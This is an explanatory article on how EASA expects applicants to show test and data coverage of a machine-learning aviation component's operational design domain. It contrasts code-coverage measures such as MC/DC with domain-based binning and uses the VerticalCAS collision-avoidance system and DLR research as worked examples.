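# Measuring how completely a machine-learning aviation system has been tested across its operational design domain, against EASA's expectations

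## How aviation software is normally verified, and why learned functions need a different kind of coverage

Operational design domain (ODD) coverage measures how much of a machine-learning component's intended operating range its data and tests have reached. The ODD is the written statement of that range, including the altitudes, speeds, light levels and other conditions in which the component should work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and much of their equipment in the European Union, expects a company seeking approval to show that its tests cover the whole ODD. EASA does not prescribe how to calculate this coverage. Aviation software has had coverage measures for decades, but the established ones count lines and branches of code and are nearly worthless for a neural network.

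### Assurance levels and code coverage

Certification is an authority's formal finding that an aircraft or its equipment meets the safety rules. The company applying for it (the applicant) first works out what would happen if a given function failed, and grades the effect as no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Under the US advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1*, a catastrophic failure on a large aeroplane should have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

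Engineers can estimate such a rate for a pump or a relay because parts wear out and leave records. Software faults are mistakes in requirements, design or coding that are present from the first day, and nobody has a credible way to put a figure like one in a billion on them. Authorities therefore ask for rigour in development instead. In response to comments from Airbus on a rule proposal, EASA explained that for development errors, a safety objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, known as an assurance level. There are five levels, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those with no safety effect. Developers must produce the most evidence for level A software, but even this software has no measured failure rate.

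For software, the main standard is DO-178C, which appears in Europe as ED-12C. Developers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level ones, and write code from those. They then write tests from the requirements and check the tests in two ways. For requirements coverage, they check that every requirement has tests for both normal and abnormal inputs. For structural coverage, they run those same tests and record which parts of the code execute. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains both checks for the standard's previous edition. Code that no test reached indicates a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody asked for. Finding unrequested functions is a major reason to measure structural coverage, because tests written from requirements aren't designed to find behaviour that no requirement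 mentions.

The required coverage depends on the software level. At level C, tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose a warning should sound if A or B is true. Two tests, one with only A true and one with neither true, produce both outcomes of the decision, but code that omitted B would pass them. MC/DC requires a third test, with only B true, which exposes the omission. A decision with *n* independent inputs needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report airborne code with decisions of more than 36 conditions. For 36 inputs, MC/DC can need as few as 37 tests, while trying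 every combination at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years.

Code coverage works as well as it does because branches in hand-written code reflect distinctions that engineers chose to make, and a neural network has no such branches. If a program contains the line "if altitude is below 1,000 feet", an engineer had a reason to treat low flight differently, so tests that take both sides of the branch also sample two regions of the input that the engineer thought distinct. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) makes this point about MC/DC, whose conditions describe scenarios that follow naturally from dividing up the input space.

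### One test executes a whole network

A small example in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem. The network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and passes them through two hidden layers of three neurons each before the output. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights and adds the results. It passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The sums in the first layer are 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. The first layer passes on three values, a, b and c, and the sums in the second layer are 2a − 7b + c, 3a + 6b − 5c and −a + 4b + 9c.

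| Input (x₁, x₂) | First layer passes on | Second layer passes on |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 8 |
| (0, −1) | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 12, 8 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.8, 1.2, 0 |
| (0.1, 0), with the weight 4 changed to −4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A program for this network needs a loop that multiplies and adds, and one shared comparison with zero. The input (0, 1) runs all of this code. It produces both positive and negative sums, so the comparison comes out both true and false. Because the comparison contains only one condition, this single test achieves full statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer say in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that, for networks in general, one test case can be enough for 100% coverage.

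Now suppose the weight 4 should have been −4, or the reverse. The test at (0, 1) cannot detect the error, because x₁ is zero there and the weight is multiplied by it. At (0.1, 0) the two versions behave quite differently, as the last two rows show. Both versions have the same code and the same coverage report. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and code coverage gives almost no information about them.

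Researchers have tried to apply structural coverage to neural networks by counting neurons instead of statements. Neuron coverage, which *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents as an adaptation of statement coverage, requires that at least one test activate each hidden neuron. In the small network, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) together activate all six neurons, even though x₁ is zero in both. Sun and colleagues proposed stricter measures modelled on MC/DC. One of them, sign-sign coverage, uses pairs of inputs between which one neuron switches on or off, the others in its layer do not, and a neuron in the next layer switches as a result. Tests generated to satisfy these measures found adversarial examples, pairs of almost indistinguishable inputs that receive contradictory answers.

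A high coverage score may not mean a better test set. In a small experiment on an image classifier, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each. Sets with higher sign-sign coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial inputs, with a rank correlation of −0.54. Adversarial inputs are only a stand-in for the faults that would matter in flight, so the experiment does not rule out using such scores, but it gives an applicant little reason to offer one as evidence.

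Cheng and colleagues argue that MC/DC itself is either trivial or intractable for a neural network. A network built with the smooth function tanh has no branches to cover. If each ReLU neuron counts as a branch, 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cheng and colleagues regard neuron-based measures as a complement to their own approach of partitioning the operating conditions and checking which ones the data include. EASA's notion of coverage also concerns the space of inputs and conditions.

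### EASA's terms and the W-shaped process

The terms used here come from EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (second issue, 2024). An AI/ML constituent is the part of a system that contains the trained model and the conventional processing directly around it. In a camera-based landing aid, it might consist of the code that crops and rescales each image, the network, and the code that turns the network's output into a runway position.

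The operational domain (OD) covers the conditions for which the applicant designs the whole AI-based system. The ODD covers the constituent alone, in finer detail. It lists parameters with their ranges and, where needed, their distributions. It also records dependencies, since the sensible range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For the landing aid, the OD might include rain and haze, while the ODD would add image brightness, contrast and blur from camera vibration. An ODD range is often narrower than the corresponding OD range, because the model may not perform well enough in some conditions, such as the worst weather. Occasionally it is wider, when extra data from beyond the operating limits improve the model near them.

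Developers of a learned function keep three sets of data apart. They use training data to set the model's weights, and validation data to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers. (This use of "validation" regularly causes confusion, because elsewhere in aviation the word means checking that the requirements are the right ones.) They use test data to assess the finished model. The test data must be independent of the training data; otherwise a model that had only memorised its examples would score highly.

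Learning assurance is EASA's name for the planned activities that give confidence in a function learned from data. EASA draws them as a W. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to design and code, then up through tests at each level. For an AI/ML constituent there are two descents and two climbs:

1. Engineers capture the requirements for the constituent, including its ODD.
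2. They collect and prepare the data.
3. They choose the type of model and the training settings, train the model, and verify the result.
4. They convert the trained model into an inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's own hardware.
5. They verify that version too, integrate it, and check the constituent against its requirements.

The W has a second climb because converting a network can change its behaviour. A network trained on powerful workstations may produce slightly different outputs on a small onboard processor. In practice, engineers don't always follow the steps in order, and a poor result at step 3 can send them back to the data or to the ODD itself.

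EASA currently accepts models trained on labelled examples only if no item in the constituent is assigned level A or B, so level C is the highest allowed. The conventional structural objective at level C is statement coverage, which a neural network meets the first time it runs.

### Why there is no established method

In conventional software, a requirement such as "the system shall warn the crew when hydraulic pressure falls below a set value" leads to a few lines of code and a few obvious tests. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee drafting a planned standard for machine learning in aviation, describes conventional source code as traceable to functional requirements and the low-level design of a learned model as not directly traceable. The constituent as a whole still has requirements, but they tend to be broad, so there is no longer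 a detailed list that keeps testing finite. For example, "Give a safe advisory throughout the ODD" is one requirement, and a conventional requirements-coverage table would mark it as covered after one test.

The model does not supply a replacement either. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, one for each pattern of active neurons, but training determines the boundaries and retraining moves them. They do not correspond to anything a pilot or engineer would recognise. Engineers therefore have to impose their own division, usually by cutting each parameter's range into intervals, or bins. A cell is one combination of bins, with one bin from each parameter. The ODD rarely specifies how wide the bins should be. If they are wide, a handful of tests can reach every cell but leave large gaps inside them, while narrower bins multiply the work.

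The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters, since *n* parameters with *k* bins each give *kⁿ* cells. Ten parameters with ten bins each give 10 billion cells, and a simulator that completed 1,000 runs a second would need about 116 days to visit each cell once. An eleventh parameter would raise that to more than three years, and a twelfth to nearly 32. Ten bins is also fairly coarse, as each bin would span 300 feet of a 3,000-foot altitude range. Using even fewer bins reduces the count, but it can remain very large when there are many parameters. Cheng and colleagues give an example from automated driving in which twenty conditions still produce about 3.5 billion cells.

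No published standard settles these choices. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) states that no standardised engineering method connects an abstract ODD with verifiable evidence of coverage. In August 2025, the committee behind ED-324 aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, with a first issue covering only up to level C. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, from the European half of that committee, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

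### VerticalCAS, a system with five inputs

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested their method on VerticalCAS, a research system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The system is small enough to follow by hand. It takes in the vertical geometry of an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, and advises the pilot on vertical movement, for instance to climb or descend, but the pilot flies the aircraft. The DLR team's ranges, given below, differ slightly from those in the original research because the team reused scenarios from its earlier simulations.

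| Input | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | Height of the intruder relative to one's own aircraft; positive when the intruder is above |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | Positive in a climb |
| Intruder vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | Positive in a climb |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | Time left until the two aircraft are nearest to each other |
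| Previous advisory | Nine values | The advice given one time step earlier |

Unlike the other inputs, which describe the encounter, the last one describes the system's own recent output. It is included because the advice could otherwise flip between climb and descend from one moment to the next.

Suppose the intruder is flying level, 500 feet above one's own aircraft, which is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute, and closest approach is 20 seconds away. At 25 feet a second, one's own aircraft climbs 500 feet in that time, and the two meet at the same height. If it is descending at the same rate instead, they pass 1,000 feet apart. With the original climb but only 5 seconds left, they pass 375 feet apart. None of these values is dangerous alone. A test campaign could include every relative altitude, vertical rate and time in the table at least once and still never try the combination that ends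 in a collision. Coverage therefore has to count combinations, and even for these five inputs the DLR team's full division produces more than 55 million of them.

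## What EASA expects as evidence, and what it leaves open

EASA's 2024 concept paper sets out a series of objectives, from the written description of the ODD to a final check on the completed tests. Under most of them, EASA adds an "anticipated" means of compliance (MOC), which describes the kind of evidence it expects to accept. Each objective has a code, such as DM-08. DM codes cover data management, LM codes cover the learning process, and DA codes mostly cover plans and requirements. The paper does not require a test in each of the more than 55 million cells in the DLR team's division of VerticalCAS, and it gives no figure for how many may stay empty.

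The concept paper, which is not law, offers what EASA calls a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive or detailed guidance. EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval. It may still apply the objectives to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how EASA and the applicant will handle an issue the existing rules do not settle. Objective DA-01 calls for a plan that sets out the proposed means of compliance for each learning assurance objective. An applicant can use this plan to seek EASA's agreement on details such as a bin width or coverage threshold before paying for the tests.

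### Describing the domain and setting the data requirements

Under DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the ODD and traces them to parameters of the OD where a counterpart exists. Relative altitude in VerticalCAS would have a counterpart, since the whole system must also work over a range of vertical separations. The previous advisory probably would not, because it describes the system's own output. EASA expects the definition to come from industry standards, the most relevant of which is still a draft. It also expects applicants to pay particular attention to unusual data, for which its glossary has exact terms. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

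| Term | EASA's meaning | Example for VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | A value that occurs rarely for one parameter | An intruder descending at 3,100 ft/min |
| Corner case | A combination of values from two or more parameters, each of them rare | Both aircraft climbing or descending at more than 3,000 ft/min |
| Infeasible corner case | A corner case outside the intended function, and so outside the ODD | Two aircraft deliberately flying in close formation |
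| Outlier | Data outside the range of at least one parameter | An intruder 2,000 ft above |
| Inlier | A wrong value that falls inside the ODD because of a data-handling error | A climb rate in metres per minute, labelled as feet per minute |
| Novelty | Data that appear to lie inside the ODD only because the ODD lacks a parameter | A false altitude report from the intruder, when the ODD has no parameter for altitude error |

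Several of these affect a coverage count directly. An inlier can make a cell look covered when no test reached it. If an intruder climbs at 500 metres (about 1,640 feet) a minute and the data file records 500 feet a minute, the encounter is counted in the wrong bin, and the number looks plausible. Edge and corner cases depend on what is rare, so an applicant cannot identify them without some estimate of how often each value occurs. A novelty points to a fault in the ODD itself, and adding the missing parameter changes the whole set of cells.

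Objective DA-04 concerns the data quality requirements, which are the applicant's written standards for its training, validation and test data. They cover the origin, accuracy, resolution and labelling of the data, among other things, and must also address completeness, representativeness and the independence of the three data sets. EASA's glossary defines a data set as complete if it "sufficiently" covers the entire space of the ODD, where "sufficiently" means as specified in the data quality requirements. Because the applicant writes those requirements, it also proposes how much coverage is enough. One company might require a single data point in every cell, while another might require 30 points in cells where a collision is possible and accept fewer elsewhere. Both would have defined completeness in EASA's sense, but EASA could still reject either definition as too weak.

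EASA anticipates stricter requirements at higher assurance levels. For example, it might tolerate some shared data between the training and test sets of a low-criticality application, but would require strict independence between them for a more critical one. It gives no comparable example for completeness, so a developer cannot tell how much denser the data should be at level C than at level D.

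Under DA-07, the applicant then has to confirm that the requirements are the right ones. For the ODD, EASA anticipates a review by specialists in the integration of the affected system and in the development of the constituent. They check whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. They also review conditions described in words, such as weather or the period of the year. EASA suggests no calculation here, and it is hard to see what calculation could replace this review, since a computer can count only the parameters that somebody has already identified.

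### What the data sets have to show

Under DM-07, the applicant should verify the data throughout the data management process, and the anticipated means of compliance have separate entries for completeness, representativeness and independence.

For completeness (DM-07-1), the applicant reviews each data set against the requirements and the defined ODD. EASA acknowledges that reliable information about how often things happen in the ODD is hard to get. The assessment must therefore proceed case by case, with several methods and tools, and in most cases it "requires extensive expert work and expert judgement". As an example, the paper describes dividing the input space into hypercubes, with one dimension per operating parameter. The applicant then analyses completeness by counting the points in each hypercube.

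The number of intervals along each dimension follows from "the granularity required for the associated operating parameter". EASA does not explain how to find that granularity, or how many points a hypercube should contain. For VerticalCAS, bins of 300 feet and bins of 30 feet would both fit that wording. EASA also does not require hypercubes. It lists other techniques from MLEAP, a research project it funded through the EU's Horizon Europe programme, and EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* proposes a grid for choosing among them.

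Representativeness (DM-07-2) concerns how often each condition appears in the data. EASA's glossary defines a data set as representative when its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those in the intended application. Under DM-07-2 itself, however, EASA wants evidence that the data come from the input space "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently". In statistics, uniform sampling gives every region of equal size the same chance, which would be wrong for nearly any real operation. The words in brackets therefore have to override "uniformly", a reading the glossary supports. EASA also advises applicants to settle their requirements for the statistical technique before choosing it. Otherwise they could run several tests and report only the most favourable result.

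Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose one cell contains one in a million of the encounters that aircraft meet. A test set sampled from real traffic would need about three million independent encounters for a 95% chance of including at least one from that cell. The applicant could fill the cell far more easily by constructing the encounter on purpose, but if it did this for thousands of rare cells, the test set would no longer resemble real traffic. EASA expects the test data to have both properties but does not explain how to reconcile them. Keeping two labelled subsets, one sampled from expected traffic and one built to fill gaps, would be a reasonable solution, but the applicant would have to propose it.

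Part of the reason EASA cares about representativeness lies in another objective, LM-04, under which the applicant provides generalisation bounds. These limit the difference between the error that developers measure and the error the system will make in service. Such a bound has the form

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

where E_in is the error on the development data, E_out is the expected error in operation, ε is the largest tolerable gap between them and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The statement holds for data drawn from the same distribution as the operation. If the development data contain twice as many slow climbs as real traffic, the bound describes a mixture of encounters that the aircraft will not meet. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. It points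 to bounds calculated during testing as an alternative, which need a large test set as well.

For independence (DM-07-5), the test set in a safety-related application should share no data point with the training or validation sets. Under the glossary definition, the sets should also have some statistical independence, which matters for sequential data. Suppose VerticalCAS records a simulated encounter once a second. If the tenth second goes into the training set and the eleventh into the test set, the sets share no data point, but the aircraft have barely moved, so the test point adds little to what was in the training data. Splitting the data by whole encounters avoids this.

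EASA prefers real test data, supplemented with synthetic data where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. It has so far identified one exception, for surrogate models, which are mathematical models that stand in for a complex system such as an aircraft's performance. Their test data may come entirely from a high-fidelity model. The general preference is hard to meet for a collision-avoidance system, because nobody can collect enough real near-collisions for its cells. An applicant would have to rely heavily on simulation and justify doing so.

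An applicant can also lose coverage after achieving it. If developers correct the data or the training settings in response to poor test results, they may have to create a new, independent test set, because the old one has now influenced the model. The new set must also cover the ODD, which is a reason to keep some data in reserve.

### Stability, and the two closing checks

A test set can show how well a model performs at the points it contains. Under LM-12, the applicant also verifies that the trained model is stable when inputs shift slightly, for example through sensor noise. This verification covers the whole ODD, including edge and corner cases. The glossary defines a model as stable if any two inputs x and x′ that differ by less than δ produce outputs f(x) and f(x′) that differ by less than ε. (This δ is a distance, unlike the probability in the generalisation bound.) The applicant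 chooses the acceptable levels, but EASA wants the size of the disturbance to be representative of the ODD.

This definition suits a model that estimates a number, such as distance to a runway, but it needs adapting for VerticalCAS, which picks one advisory from a list. At the boundary between encounters that produce different advisories, an arbitrarily small change in altitude changes the advice. The applicant would have to apply the definition to the network's numerical outputs before the final choice, or state which changes of advice are harmless and where. LM-12 therefore needs its own tests and acceptance rule, and a table of filled cells would not satisfy it.

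Near the end of the process, the applicant checks that its earlier checks were adequate, a step EASA calls verification of verification. DM-08 covers this step for the data and the ODD. Its anticipated means of compliance include confirming that the applicant identified the input space correctly, reassessing the ODD, and checking all three data sets against the data management requirements. The last item, the closest the paper comes to a coverage requirement, is to verify that the test data reach the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but EASA does not define "necessary level". The applicant can start on DM-08 early but can finish only after verifying the inference model on its target hardware, so a coverage figure from the first round of training is provisional.

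LM-16 is the corresponding check on the trained model. The applicant confirms that the test procedures and results are correct, explains any discrepancies, and shows that the verification methods cover all the requirements. Two further items concern the ODD:

- an evaluation of the model's performance that covers "all pairs of ODD parameters";
- coverage of the whole ODD in the work on stability.

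Under LM-16, pairwise combinations are enough only for the performance item. Stability must extend over the whole ODD, and DM-08 still applies to the test data. IMP-12, the equivalent closing check for the complete constituent, mentions only pairs, but IMP-09 separately calls for the inference model to be stable throughout the ODD.

With the bins that Stefani and colleagues chose for VerticalCAS, pairwise coverage requires testing 19,280 pairs of bins from different parameters, whereas full coverage requires testing more than 55 million cells. But pairwise coverage can miss the collision course in the earlier example, which depends on the combination of four values: the relative altitude, the two vertical rates and the time left. A test set could contain every pair of those values, spread over different encounters, without containing the collision.

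EASA does not specify which values the tests must combine within each pair of parameters. VerticalCAS has five parameters and therefore ten pairs. Software testers usually take pairwise coverage to mean every combination of two values or intervals, one from each parameter. That is the sensible interpretation here, but the tests it requires again depend on how wide the applicant makes the bins.

EASA may not have meant DM-08 to require a test point in every cell, because LM-16 has a separate item on pairs. A test set with a point in every cell already contains every pair of bins, so under that requirement the item would add nothing if the applicant used the same bins and data for both. LM-16 may instead concern the analysis of results, in which case an applicant would report the error rate for each pair of conditions as well as showing that it had tested them. The text supports both readings,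 and an applicant can meet both by reporting performance for each pair.

### Three claims that share the word "completeness"

The objectives use "complete" and "completeness" for different claims. An applicant could have good evidence for one claim and very little for the others.

| Claim | Where EASA addresses it | Main evidence | A failure in VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ODD is fully described | DA-07, DM-08 | Expert review of parameters, ranges and dependencies | The ODD omits errors in the intruder's reported altitude |
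| The data cover the ODD | DM-07, DM-08 | Counts of data points, together with expert judgement | No test has the intruder 100 ft below with 5 seconds left |
| The verification activities are finished | LM-16, IMP-12 | Review of test procedures, results and coverage analyses | Every cell has a test, but nobody has explained the failures |

The coverage ratio measures only whether data cover the ODD. It cannot reveal a missing parameter, because both its numerator and its denominator count cells built from the listed parameters. Suppose the VerticalCAS team reaches every cell using perfect altitude reports, but aircraft in service sometimes send reports that are wrong by 200 feet. The ratio would still be 100%. If the team added altitude error as a sixth parameter with four bins, and the existing tests all fell in the "no error" bin, the ratio would drop to 25% with no change to the system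 or its data.

Verification can also be unfinished even when the tests cover every cell, because a cell counts as covered once a test point lands in it, whatever advice the system gave there. LM-16 closes that gap, since under it the applicant is expected to confirm the results and justify the discrepancies. DM-08 deals with both the description of the ODD and the data that cover it, which may be why the two are easy to confuse.

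Stefani and colleagues in places conflate completeness of the ODD definition with completeness of testing across it. They write that an applicant must demonstrate completeness "of the ODD", and then explain this as proof that the system has been verified across all relevant operating conditions. Their method measures how much of an already defined ODD the executed scenarios cover. Under DA-07, experts still have to decide whether the five VerticalCAS inputs were the right ones.

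### Does EASA mandate complete coverage?

The DLR team states that current EASA guidelines "mandate" a demonstration of complete coverage, and describes this as requiring proof that no critical gaps exist in the ODD. If that were right, every applicant would need a criterion like the team's, which treats coverage as sufficient only when the ratio equals 1.

Some of EASA's wording supports a strict reading. DM-08, LM-12 and LM-16 all refer to the whole ODD, and the glossary refers to its "entire space". None of these passages allows an applicant to leave out a region because it is inconvenient to test. If a landing aid's ODD includes night approaches, its test data have to include them.

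The case against the word "mandate" is stronger. The concept paper is non-binding, and the item on whole-ODD coverage in DM-08 appears in an anticipated means of compliance, which is further from a fixed rule than the objective itself. The phrase "necessary level" of completeness would also be pointless if the level were always 100%. EASA says the closing checks are meant to support confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour, which is a weaker aim than proof. It also accepts that full coverage of the learning assurance objectives may not be possible in some cases, and its definition of residual risk covers the risk that remains when an applicant can only partly meet some objectives. The applicant should then design the system to minimise that risk and mitigate what is left.

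EASA's own practice has been less strict than the DLR team's criterion. ForMuLA, a report by EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace that Stefani and colleagues discuss, proposes dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. It does not specify how large the subspaces should be. In the case study, the check covered only combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, and people judged the result by looking at a plot. One case study does not set a certification standard, but this one is hard to reconcile with a demand for exhaustive proof.

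The wording is most consistent if "whole" refers to extent and "necessary level" to density. On this reading, the tests must cover every part of the ODD, while the applicant and EASA decide how finely to divide it and how many points each part needs. "Complete coverage" then has a meaning only for a stated set of bins. A coverage ratio of 1 on ten wide bins could be weaker evidence than 0.9 on a million narrow ones, depending on which bins are empty. The DLR team's criterion is defensible, and a cautious applicant might well adopt it, but EASA did not set it.

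Stefani and colleagues themselves move towards this position after the opening pages of the DLR paper. They quote the phrase about the necessary level and observe that the process for demonstrating it "remains undetermined". They also allow an applicant to exclude combinations with a negligible probability if the certification authority agrees. Another DLR paper, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026), gives a fairer description of the current texts. It describes EASA's framework as a set of high-level objectives with only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the operation into evidence for the constituent.

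EASA described its expectations in similarly broad terms in a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. EASA (2026) suggested questions for regulators to ask applicants, including whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how representative the data sets are. It also called for assurance effort in proportion to the safety risk, but gave no coverage percentage.

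### The rules still in preparation

EASA has begun turning its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice's full title, as given in Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), refers to detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. An acceptable means of compliance is a method that EASA has agreed in advance will satisfy a rule. Applicants may propose other methods, so if EASA published a coverage method as an acceptable means of compliance, it would not be the only one permitted.

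The consultation closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA's rulemaking system still showed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments. It describes the proposal as a set of general standards covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that help people or cooperate with them. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the operational domain among the proposal's main subjects. The summary EASA published with the proposal does not mention ODD coverage or any threshold for it. The 2024 wording of DM-08 and LM-16 may change in the final specifications.

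EASA must issue a further proposal before the framework applies to particular kinds of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gives 2026 as the planned year, and according to Ryan it was still to come in September. In a document setting out the rulemaking task, EASA lists all related certification specifications among the texts it intends to amend. The organisations affected range from aircraft designers to air traffic services and training schools.

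Much of this activity stems from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. EASA drafted the NPA in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which sets the requirements for high-risk AI systems. Those requirements apply to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take them into account when it makes certain rules about AI safety components. Article 10, in the same section, as adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data to be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for their purpose. This standard is also qualified, so the Act gives EASA no obvious reason to insist on a point in every cell.

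The concept paper is also due for replacement. On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 3, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which operate with little or no human intervention. The 2024 issue covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with them. VerticalCAS appears to belong in Level 1 because the pilot decides and flies. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and described the new issue as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. EASA still called it a proposed issue in its September conference paper.

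Industry is writing a more detailed standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and EASA leaves a good deal to it. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA looks to industry standards to define ODD parameters under DA-03 and expects the committee's work to refine the means of compliance for data quality under DA-04. The standard is still a draft, and its first issue will stop at level C, so it will not include coverage rules for the most critical functions. Until binding rules or acceptable means of compliance are available, EASA intends the concept paper to help applicants prepare for approval, and each applicant has to agree with EASA on the bins, the number of points and the acceptable gaps for each project.

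## Describing the operating conditions as measurable parameters

Before choosing bin widths, an applicant has to turn a phrase such as "en-route flight in controlled airspace" into the list of parameters that EASA asks for under DA-03. Every parameter needs a range, and those that are quantities also need a unit.

Werner and colleagues at DLR propose a method and apply it to pyCASX, a research collision-avoidance system written in Python. pyCASX contains VerticalCAS, which DLR often shortens to VCAS, and its counterpart HCAS, which gives advice in the horizontal plane.

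### From a concept of operations to a list

The method starts with a concept of operations, a plain description of who uses the system, what for, and how people and machine divide the work. It includes step-by-step scenarios, some of them outside the conditions the system is designed for, to show its limits and fallbacks. In the pyCASX description, both aircraft fly en route in European Class C airspace and broadcast their position, speed and altitude over a radio link called ADS-B. The system does not coordinate with the other aircraft, called the intruder.

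Engineers then turn this description into the OD. They sort the conditions into scenery (anything fixed in place), environment (weather, radio and satellite links) and dynamic elements (the aircraft themselves). Each condition gets a row in a table, with a value, a unit and a mark to include or exclude it. The pyCASX table has 37 rows. It includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and vertical rates of up to 5,000 feet a minute in either direction, and excludes adverse weather. Engineers assume that any condition without a row has no effect on the system, and they have to check this afterwards.

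The next step is to break the system's job into small functions and decide which a trained model will perform. In pyCASX, conventional equipment locates the other aircraft and displays the advisory. The neural networks only help to choose the advisory, so the ODD only has to describe what affects that choice.

To write the ODD, the engineers keep the OD rows that matter to the function and restate them in the form the model receives. VerticalCAS does not use absolute altitude, so the engineers replace the altitudes of the two aircraft with a single relative altitude. They calculate its range from other rows. If each aircraft moves vertically toward the other at 5,000 feet a minute, the gap between them closes by 10,000 feet during the system's 60-second look-ahead time, so relative altitude runs from −10,000 to 10,000 feet.

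The engineers then add any effects of the sensors, draw a diagram of the encounter to look for missing concepts, and search standards and existing data sets. For VerticalCAS, the diagram added the pilot's reaction time. A data set from the original research added nothing, because it described encounters with only four attributes and all of them were already on the list. The finished ODD has 16 entries, including these:

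| Entry | Value | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −10,000 to 10,000 ft | Blank |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | Blank |
| Time until loss of separation | 0 to 60 s | Blank |
| Vertical rate that one's own aircraft can achieve | At least 2,000 ft/min | Blank |
| Pilot's reaction time | 0 s | Constant |
| GPS inaccuracy, for each aircraft | None | Constant |

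### Distributions and dependencies

Seven of the 16 entries are constants, and the other nine have no distribution. Werner and colleagues explain that the distributions depend on data nobody has collected yet. But if developers derive the distributions from their own data, the data will match them automatically, and the comparison won't show whether the data represent real traffic.

In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) suggest basing each distribution on real operational data if possible, then on a representative simulation, then on an assumption from physics, and finally on expert knowledge or standards. The engineer records the reason for each choice and flags the parameter as undefined if none of these sources is available. For the time to closest approach in HCAS, the team chose a uniform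 distribution, because the time counts down steadily and a simulator recording at a fixed rate collects about the same number of samples from each second. For VerticalCAS, they assumed that the aircraft's own vertical rate follows a normal distribution, since aircraft seldom climb or descend at extreme rates.

The table format has another weakness, which Werner and colleagues acknowledge: it cannot express a dependency between parameters. It can state that relative altitude extends to 10,000 feet and time to 60 seconds, but not that the relevant altitudes shrink as time runs out. In their paper on completeness, Stefani and colleagues write that dependency as a formula. If the intruder flies level and one's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute, the largest height difference that can still end in a near mid-air collision is

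h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + (3,200 / 60) × τ)

where τ is the number of seconds left, 1,500 feet is the limit of that paper's ODD, and 100 feet is the vertical distance that counts as a near collision. With 10 seconds left, h_max is about 633 feet. Aircraft 1,000 feet apart at that moment are common in real traffic, so the formula does not identify impossible encounters, only ones that cannot become a near collision in time. An applicant should keep those two reasons for exclusion apart, because the model will still receive the harmless encounters in service and could give bad advice in them.

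### Sorting data against the domain

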